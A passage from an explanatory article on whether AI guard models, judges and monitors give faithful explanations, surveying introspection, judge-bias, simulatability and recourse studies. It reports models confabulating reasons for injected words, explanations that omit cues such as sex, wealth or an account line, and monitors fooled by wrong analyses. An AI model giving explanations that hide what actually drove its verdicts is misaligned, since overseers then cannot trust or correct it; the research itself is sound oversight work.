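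The model now often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason why the sentence had made it think of bread. It gave the reason confidently in one of the two published examples, but in the other it called the reason too strange and withdrew it.

Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the matching concept made the models less likely to call the word an accident. Adding an unrelated concept served as a control for the disturbance itself. Adding the matching concept after the filled-in reply had no similar effect. This suggests that the model uses its earlier internal state to decide whether an output was its own, instead of relying only on the conversation text. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested.

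The model may have been partly right to accept the word. In a related test with the same question, models could name the injected concept as the word they were thinking of, so a model with "bread" injected might have answered "bread" anyway. But its stated reason was still false, because the thought came from the injection, not the sentence.

### Defending a verdict that the monitor did not reach

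A monitor can easily face the same situation. A moderator might paste a stored verdict into a new conversation and ask for an explanation after the forum has switched to a different model. Or the system might take a majority vote over several runs, then prompt a run that voted against the majority to explain the verdict. In both cases, the conversation presents the verdict as the model's own.

Lindsey's result suggests asking the monitor whether it meant to return the verdict before asking why. If it says no, the moderator has a useful warning, but if it says yes, she still doesn't know the reason for the verdict. The account line could push the monitor's activations towards "unsafe", and the monitor could then correctly say that it meant to return the verdict but wrongly attribute it to the post.

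The warning would probably be less reliable for a monitor than it was for "bread". Lindsey suggests that the model checks how likely the output was, given its earlier activations. A random word like "bread" is very unlikely, but a monitor chooses between only two labels, so either can be fairly likely. If the guard model had given "unsafe" a probability of 45%, a prefilled "unsafe" would fit its earlier activations almost as well as "safe". An operator who can see the model's probabilities should read them directly instead of relying on the warning.

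### How well models report their internal states

The experiment with the filled-in word is one of several in which Lindsey tested whether models can report on their internal states. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. This dependence must not come from the model rereading its own text. By this standard, a guard model that always says "I flagged it because it mentions poison" could be right about why it flagged a particular post without reporting on its internal state.

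In the main experiment, Lindsey injected a concept and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model answered that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. Even its correct answers often included details that Lindsey could not verify, such as how the thought felt.

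*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports similar detection in open models and traces how it works. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, some features promote "no" as the default answer, and other features suppress them when the activations look unusual. The model uses largely different parts of the network to name the concept. Another open model could detect injections only after training on pairs of better and worse replies, not after training only to imitate good ones.

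The model can detect more than it reports, because it answers "no" by default. When the researchers removed the activity linked to refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A small trained adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false alarms. If a moderator asks a guard model whether the account line affected its verdict, the model may likewise answer "no" by default, without any internal check.

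It is also unclear how much of this counts as introspection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in additional open models, but describes other work in which models could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to their input. The models may notice only that something is odd. For a monitor, the difference matters less than whether it can identify what influenced its verdict, and noticing that something is odd doesn't identify the influence.

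### Training a model to explain its own computations

Developers could train models on explanations that researchers have derived from the model's own internals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this for three kinds of question about a model:

- What kinds of text activate a given feature?
- How would the output change if someone replaced part of the activations?
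- How would the answer change if someone removed part of the input, such as a hint?

They obtained reference answers for the last two by making the change and recording the result. For the first, they used descriptions from an automated tool. They then trained "explainer" models to give the reference answers. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B, stayed fixed, so even an explainer built from the same model was a separately trained copy.

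The table shows results for the first kind of question. The middle column shows how closely the explainer's descriptions matched the reference descriptions of new features. The last column shows how well its descriptions predicted the target's activity on whole activations, which were not in the training data. Both scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | Match with reference | Prediction of activity |
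|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| The target, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training improved the descriptions, and a copy of the target predicted the target's activity better than a much larger model did. Li, Guo and colleagues call this advantage privileged access and report signs of it for all three kinds of question. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, did about as well as the copy, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internal representations, which a closely related model can also have. The 70-billion-parameter model scored only 63.9 in the middle column before the team trained a mapping between the two models' activations.

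The reference descriptions are also imperfect. They scored only 43.3 at predicting the activity of the features they were written for, slightly below the trained copy's 45.1. An explainer can therefore match the reference descriptions well and still describe the model only roughly.

The question about removing part of the input is the most useful one for monitors. The forum could run its guard model on thousands of posts with and without various details, then train a copy of the model to predict which removals change the verdict. For any one post, the moderator would do better to remove the detail and rerun the guard model, but the trained copy could suggest which of many details to test first. Li, Guo and colleagues did not train explainers for guard or judge models.

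### Bias inside a judge model

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (July 2026) examined the internals of monitors. They gave seven judge models 4,500 questions with answers to score from 1 to 10, then added cues such as a supposed author or other reviewers' opinions. Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's average score, by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favourable cues had little effect overall. For Llama-3.1-8B, a note that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered the score by 1.56 points on average, and a note that most liked it also lowered the score slightly.

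For three open judges, the team recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt with and without each cue. They used the cases where the score had changed by at least two points to find a direction v in which the cue moves the activations. They then changed the activations h at one layer to

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A positive α on an answer without the cue lowered its score, as the cue would have done. A negative α on an answer with the cue brought the score back towards its original level. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

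Since the team found v from cases where the score had changed a lot, v might be a general direction for low scores. They tested this by applying the direction for one cue to answers containing a different cue. The mismatched direction had 40% to 50% of the effect of the matching one, and several times the effect of a random one. So the directions seem partly specific to each cue and partly shared. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that pushing activations along v can change scores even if the judge normally reaches its scores another way.

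The activations can also help predict which scores a cue will lower. On three sets of questions held out from training, a simple formula applied to the activations could pick the affected answer from a pair with one affected and one unaffected answer 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text did so about 63% of the time. Detecting whether an unfavourable cue was present was much easier, with about 97% accuracy. A judge's activations can therefore contain a trace of a cue that doesn't change its score, so finding a trace of the account line inside a guard model would not prove that the line affected the verdict.

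These judges normally returned a score with no reasoning, so the main experiments contain no explanations to compare with the directions.

### A jury that fails with the answer in front of it

The internals of the monitored model can also help explain a monitor's mistakes. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (November 2026) had an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-14B, look for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. They trained probes on its activations to detect whether its reasoning contained steps such as identifying a flaw. The probes worked well, but so did classifiers given only the text. The team had recorded the activations while the model reread its reasoning, so the probes may have detected what it was reading rather than how it had reached its answer.

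They therefore ran a stronger test. While the model worked on 59 tasks, they removed the variation in its activations along the direction that the probe used to detect an identified flaw. This changed 15 of the 59 verdicts, while doing the same for each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11. The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The intervention also removed the step from the reasoning in 13 of the 27 cases where it had appeared (p = 0.034). This is modest evidence that the direction affects both the reasoning and the verdict.

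A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. It was given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Its grades matched human ones 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. Across three models' analyses, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect ones. In one case, it unanimously accepted a claim that hidden null characters could make a text overflow its allotted memory. The claim was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the first null character.

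The jury's failure is not evidence that DeepSeek-14B's reasoning was unfaithful. A grader can compare an analysis with a reference answer without knowing how the model produced the analysis, and two people given the same material agreed with each other much more often than with the jury. Requiring the jury to quote code as evidence did not solve the problem, because the jury then marked almost nothing correct.

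A second experiment had the opposite result. Li, Ma and colleagues told DeepSeek-14B that an expert favoured a wrong answer to an exam question, and a monitor correctly identified whether the model had followed the expert in all 22 test cases. But a simple check of the final answer would have done as well. To find where the hint acted, the team copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it and computed

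R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted),

where m is the correct answer's lead over the hinted one. If the lead is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after copying, R is 3/6, or 0.5, so the copied activations restore half of the lead. In seven tests, the team found no location that reliably mattered more when the hint had changed the answer than when it had not. About 73% of the chains of thought mentioned the expert, but without such a location the team could not check whether those mentions described how the hint had worked.

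### What a direct comparison would require

None of the studies of judge and guard models discussed so far compares a monitor's own post-hoc explanation with its internal computation. Xu and colleagues examined judges' activations but not their explanations. Li, Ma and colleagues examined the activations of the model the jury was grading, not those of the jury itself. In the study that introduced LeanGuard, Na's probe was meant to read a guard model's verdict, not its reasons, from its activations.

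The tools for a first comparison already exist for open models. Researchers could use one set of posts to find the direction in which the account line moves a guard model's activations, then subtract that direction while the model judges new posts that include the line. They would also ask the model to explain the verdict it gives on each new post without the subtraction. They could then check whether the explanations give the account as a reason in all the cases where subtracting this direction changes the verdict but subtracting random directions doesn't, and in no other cases.

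Deleting the account line is simpler than subtracting a direction from the model's activations, and it gives much the same information. Subtracting a direction would be more useful for cues that can't be deleted, such as an angry tone, because rewriting an angry post in a calm voice may also change what it says. The researchers would still have to show that the direction represents only the tone. It might also represent intent to harm, since someone who writes angrily about a neighbour's dog may be more likely to mean to harm it.

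## Explanations that help predict what a model will do

Tracing a model's internal computation takes a lot of work and often fails. An easier test is whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers, a property called simulatability. If a guard model explains that it flagged a post because it asked for a poison, a reader would expect the model to allow a similar post that asks for a vet. Such tests provide the strongest evidence that models' explanations of their own behavior carry information, although the models tested were answering questions, not working as monitors.

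### Predictions with and without the explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model read a short description, for instance of a patient or an employee, chose one of two answers and explained the choice. The task resembles a guard model's, since the model reads a text and returns one of two labels. The test had four steps:

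1. The model answers a question about one description and explains its answer.
2. A predictor, which is another language model, sees that description and answer along with a similar description. It predicts what the model will answer for the similar one.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction again, now with the explanation.
4. The model answers the question about the similar description, which shows whether each prediction was right.

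If A₀ is the share of correct predictions without explanations and A₁ the share with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

NSG divides the gain in accuracy by the share of predictions that were wrong without explanations, so it is the net fraction of those errors that the explanations remove. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so NSG is 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35%.

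The similar descriptions are counterfactuals. For six of the seven datasets, which cover subjects such as heart disease, income and employees who quit, the team picked another record that differed in at most two features. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. The team took 1,000 pairs from each dataset.

Using existing records avoids impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried a method that changes one concept at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at or after 40. A model's answer about such a patient is weak evidence of how it assesses real ones.

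### The gains and the misleading explanations

Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows five of the models, with accuracy averaged over five predictors.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
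| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. Some of the remaining errors occur because models answer the same question differently on different runs, which no explanation could predict. Even a perfect predictor would have reached an NSG of only about 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B.

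The last column gives the explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, those after which all five predictors were wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between crashing a car into a barrier, which would kill four men inside, and swerving into four women on a crossing. It chose the barrier and explained that a car should generally stay on its path rather than swerve into pedestrians. When the team swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so it chose the outcome in which the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

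The rate of misleading explanations is probably an overestimate, because it includes cases where the predictors would also have been wrong without the explanation. To find how often explanations misled all five predictors, one would have to count only the cases where at least one predictor was right without the explanation.

The team randomized whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, so the results mix explanations written after the answer with explanations that could have influenced it.

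### Prediction is not description

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers without describing how the model reaches them. Someone who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it adds by carrying the 1 would correctly predict its answers to other sums, although Lindsey and colleagues found no carrying step when they traced its computation. Hong and Roth (2026) acknowledge in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that an explanation can improve predictions while still being merely persuasive.

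In a blog post about their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues reply to part of this. They want to know whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning, even if writing it didn't help produce the answer. They expect future models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make a test less useful if it requires the written text to have contributed to the answer. This is a fair defence of testing post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't deal with the arithmetic example.

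Mayne and colleagues also tested whether any sensible explanation would help, regardless of its source. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. If explanations only supply general background, the replacements should work as well as the originals.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
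|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low pay for someone of her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not. All five predictors predicted both models' answers correctly when they had each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

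The advantage is real but small. Another model's explanation produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, although that model had no access to how the first one reached its answer. Perhaps the models use similar criteria, so an explanation by one is roughly true of another. Or the predictor may mostly be learning about the subject from the explanations, such as which symptoms matter in heart disease. In either case, an auditor who reads a guard model's explanation learns little that a different model's explanation couldn't have provided.

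The small advantage also doesn't prove that a model inspects its own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues suggest in their post that a model may have learned facts about its own behaviour during training. For example, GPT-5.2 could have learned that it usually gives weight to an employee's time at the company, and could then write this without checking whether it had done so in this case.

### Human readers and model predictors

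All the predictors in that study were language models, and people may benefit less. Hong and Roth showed 28 people a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. When they also saw an explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be chance. Some people switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail in the explanation. After reading the guard model's explanations, the forum's moderator may likewise overestimate how well she understands it.

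In the same study, explanations raised the accuracy of language models acting as predictors by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. These predictors could decline to answer, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. On the items that people also judged, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for a human reader.

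Better predictors also gain less from explanations. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker predictors by 11 to 12 points and that of the two stronger ones by about 5. The NSG, which divides the gain by the room for improvement, still works out higher for the weaker predictors (about 34%) than for the stronger ones (about 23%). Without explanations, the weaker predictors often predicted that a changed description would change the answer. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18%. Some of the gain therefore comes from correcting the predictor's bias towards expecting a change.

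Findings differ on whether post-hoc explanations are less useful than chains of thought. Hong and Roth's January study found them about equally useful to model predictors. In their later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, post-hoc explanations added only 2.8 to 4.5 points to the share of exactly correct predictions, while chains of thought added 18 to 24. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' short explanations in the reply helped more than their hidden reasoning, which was about five times as long.

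The tasks probably explain some of this. In the later study by Hong and Roth, both questions were about the same passage, so a chain of thought could reveal what the passage did or did not contain. One chain included the fact that the passage never mentioned an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the predictor correctly predicted that the model would leave a question about that office unanswered. Chains written by Llama 3 8B added 24.0 points when the predictor was predicting Llama's answers and still added 18.2 on average when it was predicting other models' answers.

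A predictor may also ignore the explanation and answer the question itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found signs of this with explanations of small text classifiers. They chose test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors given only the task and the label names scored above 70%. Adding explanations usually changed few of their predictions.

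When the team replaced the label names with codes such as "Class 1", the highest-scoring explanation only revealed which name belonged to which code and contained no information about how the classifier worked. NSG subtracts the predictor's accuracy without explanations, so what the predictor can work out alone doesn't raise the score. But the score still rises when an explanation happens to supply information about the task.

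### How a gain can hide an omission

Explanations can be useful on average and still always leave out a forbidden cue. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 pairs of similar inputs for the pet owners' forum. In 900 pairs, the posts differ in wording. In the other 100, only the account line differs, and this changes the guard model's verdict in 60 of those pairs. The guard model's explanations are fairly accurate about how it treats the posts but never mention the account line.

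| What differs | Pairs | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post | 900 | 640 | 760 | 46% |
| Only the account line | 100 | 60 | 40 | −50% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 700 | 800 | 33% |

Without an explanation, the predictor guesses that a different account line changes the verdict, and is right 60 times out of 100. With an explanation that mentions only the post, it predicts no change and is right only 40 times. The overall NSG is still 100 / 300, or 33%, about as high as GPT-5.2's.

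The same explanations would fail a cue test because none of them would acknowledge the cue, as often happened when researchers showed judge models irrelevant labels. The two results are compatible because a cue test examines one detail, while the gain averages over everything that differs between the inputs. A tester interested in the account line therefore has to report those 100 pairs separately.

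Mayne and colleagues' results varied greatly by subject. Average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the Moral Machines dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the two models tested scored 9.4% and 2.9%. A model's real reasons may be embarrassing on the moral and bias questions, which could explain the low scores, but the datasets also differ in other ways, including difficulty.

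They also looked at which changed features were associated with misleading explanations. For predictions of income, the main ones were education and occupation, while race, sex and age made no difference. This is only mildly reassuring, because a feature that rarely affects the answer will rarely cause a misleading explanation, even if the model's explanations never mention it. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white executive who had never married, and gave her job as the main reason. It predicted a low income for an otherwise identical black executive who was divorced. The first explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. Since both had changed, the example doesn't show which one mattered.

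A training experiment gives further evidence that cue tests and general prediction measure different things. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for chains of thought that helped a predictor. In one version, the prompt contained a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the predictor had to work out what the model would answer without it. When a chain of thought omitted the cue's influence, the model rewrote it to state that influence, and the team trained the model on the rewrite. In the other version, the predictor had to predict the model's answers to related questions.

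Training with cues raised the score for detecting their influence by 35 points. The score combines the predictor's accuracy on answers the cue influenced with its accuracy on answers the cue didn't influence, so a model can't do well by always reporting that it used the cue. Training on related questions improved prediction by only 2 points. The improvement from training with cues didn't extend to cues that argued against an option instead of for one. The models may have learned a fairly narrow habit of reporting a certain kind of cue.

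Mayne and colleagues prefer general prediction partly because planted cues no longer change the newest models' answers. Anthropic dropped its cue test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But some cues still work on some models. Hase and Potts's training cues changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers to exam questions, and in tests by Lukassen and colleagues, invented citations still changed many of the newer judge models' verdicts.

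### What moves the answer and what the explanation mentions

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) designed a test that reveals what an explanation leaves out, which a single score for prediction doesn't. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' sexes, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age and skills but never sex.

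The test compares two quantities for each concept in a question, such as a candidate's age or a patient's symptoms:

- **Effect on the answer.** GPT-4o rewrites the question with the concept changed or removed, and the tested model answers each version 50 times. The effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the new and original versions. This is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution, and grows as they move apart.
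- **Mention rate.** This is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between how much each concept influences the model's answers and how often the model's explanations mention it. It is close to 1 if the explanations mention influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely. The explanations were chains of thought, which the models wrote before answering rather than afterwards.

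Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 medical ones.

| Model | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The uncertainty is too large to rank the models. On social bias, for example, the plausible range is 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. Scores for individual questions are even less reliable. On one question, all three concepts had the same tiny effect on Claude's answers, 0.03, leaving almost no variation to correlate. Claude still scored 0.45, probably because the statistical method assumes that a model is similarly faithful on all questions and uses data from the other questions to estimate each score.

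The patterns of omission are more useful than the scores. On the social bias questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o nearly always mentioned what people were doing and almost never mentioned who they were, regardless of how much each had affected the answer. One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked which was incompetent. Both models nearly always answered that this couldn't be determined because the situation was ambiguous. When the team removed the mentions of wealth, the models often chose the man who asked for help, although the situation was just as ambiguous.

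Matton and colleagues conclude that safety training had made the models cautious about any question that mentioned a social group, and that the models' explanations did not reveal this. A guard model might likewise flag a post for naming a religion but cite the post's tone in its explanation. Even though the undisclosed reason would be caution rather than prejudice, the explanation would mislead an engineer trying to reduce false alarms.

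When the team swapped the two men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one. Its explanations didn't mention wealth as a reason. This is the more familiar kind of omission, where an explanation leaves out a bias that affected the answer.

Explanations can also omit a legitimate influence on the answer. One medical question was about the best long-term treatment for a young woman with signs of an eating disorder. Of the concepts the team examined, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. So a monitor's explanation may leave out an important part of a post even when no forbidden cue is involved.

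The method depends on GPT-4o to edit the questions and to detect which concepts the explanations mention, and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes. The method also changes one concept at a time, which can produce odd cases when concepts are linked, like the patient with an impossible age at menopause. For the medical questions, the edits only removed concepts and did not give them new values.

### Follow-up questions to the monitored model

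OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a way to get more information after a model has answered, by questioning that model rather than its monitor. The researchers left the model's original prompt, reasoning and answer in the conversation and asked about the behaviour they were looking for, such as whether it had made real use of a hint or had done "something sketchy". The model reasoned again before replying, and a separate monitor read the new reasoning.

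This improved detection on average across OpenAI's 13 evaluations and four of its reasoning models. It helped most when the model had done little reasoning the first time. Asking the same question repeatedly and giving the monitor all the new reasoning helped further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's new answer. OpenAI concludes that the models are not forthcoming with the user but reveal more in their reasoning. The models in Young's hint experiments showed the same pattern.

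OpenAI calls the results preliminary because it tried only a few kinds of question. The results also don't show that the models were recalling something they had left unwritten, since a model that rereads its own transcript can notice that its answer matches the hint, as an outside reader could. Researchers could test for this by giving the same transcript and question to a different model, much as Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models.

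The pet owners' forum could try the method on a guard model that reasons in a separate channel, like gpt-oss-safeguard. The moderator would ask the guard model whether the account line had affected its verdict, and a second model would read both its new reasoning and its reply. She could first test this on posts where deleting the line had changed the verdict and posts where it had not. If the new reasoning cited the line as an influence equally often in both groups, the question would be prompting that explanation, and she could not rely on it.

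## Explaining a decision made by known rules

In most tests of a monitor's explanation, nobody knows for certain what produced the verdict. Researchers can avoid this problem by having an ordinary program decide by fixed rules, which lets them compute the true reasons. A language model then explains the program's decision rather than its own. According to *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, language models increasingly write the explanations that people receive when such a program turns down a request.

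### A true reason that doesn't help

One example in the study comes from public housing in the United States. A family has net assets above the limit and also owns a home it could live in. Gemma-4-12B, an open model, received the rules and the application and explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit of $100,000. The explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but it leaves out the home. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

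eCFR's *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets* joins the two conditions with "or", so either is enough for a refusal. It also exempts families that are offering their home for sale. This family might have avoided the second condition by putting its home on the market, but the explanation gave the family no reason to look into that.

### Recourse validity

The study calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the refusal while everything else, including the request itself, stays the same. If the request could change, some useless advice would count. For example, one of the rule systems blocks software containers with special privileges unless the request is an update. Changing the request to an update would get past the rule, but it wouldn't help a developer who wants to create something new.

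A "reason" here is a smallest set of facts that, together with the request, forces a refusal whatever the other facts are. The housing application has two reasons with one fact each, the assets and the home. Let Δ be the changeable facts that an explanation cites, and R₁, …, Rₙ the reasons for the refusal. The explanation is recourse-valid if and only if

Δ ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i,

which means that it cites at least one fact from every reason. If it misses a reason completely, all the facts in that reason stay the same and force another refusal. If it cites something from every reason, the facts it leaves alone don't contain a complete reason, so they can't force a refusal and some change to the cited facts must work.

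A single reason is therefore enough only if it shares a fact with every other reason. Suppose the pet owners' forum bans new members from posting links or photos, and a new member's post contains both. One reason to block the post is that she is new and it contains a link, and the other is that she is new and it contains a photo. The explanation "New members may not post links" is recourse-valid because it cites her being new, which is part of both reasons. She can wait until she is no longer new. But if she only deletes the link, the forum will still block the post because of the photo. This makes recourse validity a generous standard, since it counts changes that the explanation never suggests.

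### True reasons and working explanations

The study used simplified versions of seven real rule systems. Three decide on food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States, and four control access to computing systems. Each system supplied 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with only one. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations under various prompts, the default one asking for two to four sentences. Another model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and a program computed whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal. When one person labelled 200 explanations by hand, the result on recourse was the same in 95% of cases.

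The table shows some of the models' results for refusals with several reasons.

| Model | Named a true reason | Recourse-valid | Recourse-valid when asked for every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 74% | 24% | 58% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88% | 23% | 84% |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 96% | 65% | 88% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 96% | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 99% | 99% |
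| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 99% | 99% |

Gemma-3-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5 named a true reason about equally often, but Haiku's explanations were recourse-valid four times as often. A model can score higher on recourse than on naming a true reason, because it can cite one fact from each reason without stating any reason in full.

The study measured how well a correctness check separates explanations that give recourse from those that don't. It used AUROC, the probability that the check scores a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance. On refusals with a single reason, checking whether the smaller open models had named a true reason gave an AUROC of 0.93. On refusals with several reasons, the same check gave 0.49 across all 20 models. This result follows from the rules, because in six of the seven systems, 95% to 100% of the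 refusals with several reasons had no single reason that would give recourse by itself. In the seventh, which controls access to GitHub projects, the reasons all involve the user's role, and the check reached 0.78.

Judge models asked about correctness did little better. Three of them rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, and their ratings separated working from failing explanations with scores of only 0.56 to 0.62. When the prompt instead asked whether changing the cited facts would reverse the refusal, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. A judge model can therefore be useful here if it is asked about the outcome, but the exact computation is needed to find out which judges are good enough.

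In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in models that make the decision themselves, which is closer to a monitor's work. In one example, two chains of thought correctly reject a claim. The first relies on a missed deadline, even though a valid waiver had excused it. The second notes the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage. Across six models, an average of 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete or inconsistent justifications, and the best of 18 existing evaluators detected them with an AUROC of only 0.57. The standard is strict, since an argument sufficient for the decision can still count as incomplete. The benchmark also assesses only the stated grounds, which may not be what caused the decisions.

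### More reasons, and asking for all of them

The five frontier models in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* gave recourse in 92% to 99% of refusals that had several reasons. Their scores, like those of every other group, fell when there were many reasons.

| Number of reasons | Smaller open models | Smaller open models, asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning on | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
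| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Only 34 of the refusals had four or more reasons, so the last row is less certain than the others. Setting three of the frontier models to reason harder on these refusals raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 76% to 93% but Haiku only from 76% to 78%.

Adding one sentence that asked for every rule behind the refusal helped all 14 open models that had scored below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The frontier models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve. With the added sentence, the eleven smaller open models cited an average of 4.6 facts instead of 3.3, and for ten of them a larger share of the cited facts was irrelevant.

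The researcher asked three of the models what the applicant would need to change, which is the question an applicant would most naturally ask, but they gave recourse about as rarely as before. When the researcher applied their suggested changes exactly as written, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval. Addressing the explanation to the applicant helped many of the smaller models, but mostly because that prompt also allowed a longer text.

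Computing all the reasons first and putting them in the prompt gave the best results for these three models, raising average recourse validity to 95%. An organisation that runs its own rules can do this. Some refusals have no remedy, because at least one reason depends on something the applicant can't change, such as citizenship. The study did not measure whether models tell applicants when this is the case.

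### When the model doesn't see the rules

In another condition, the model saw the request and the refusal but not the rules. Gemma-4-31B, the only one of the larger models tested this way, fell from 97% to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% on public housing. Its good results had therefore depended on reading the rules, since without them it had to guess which facts mattered.

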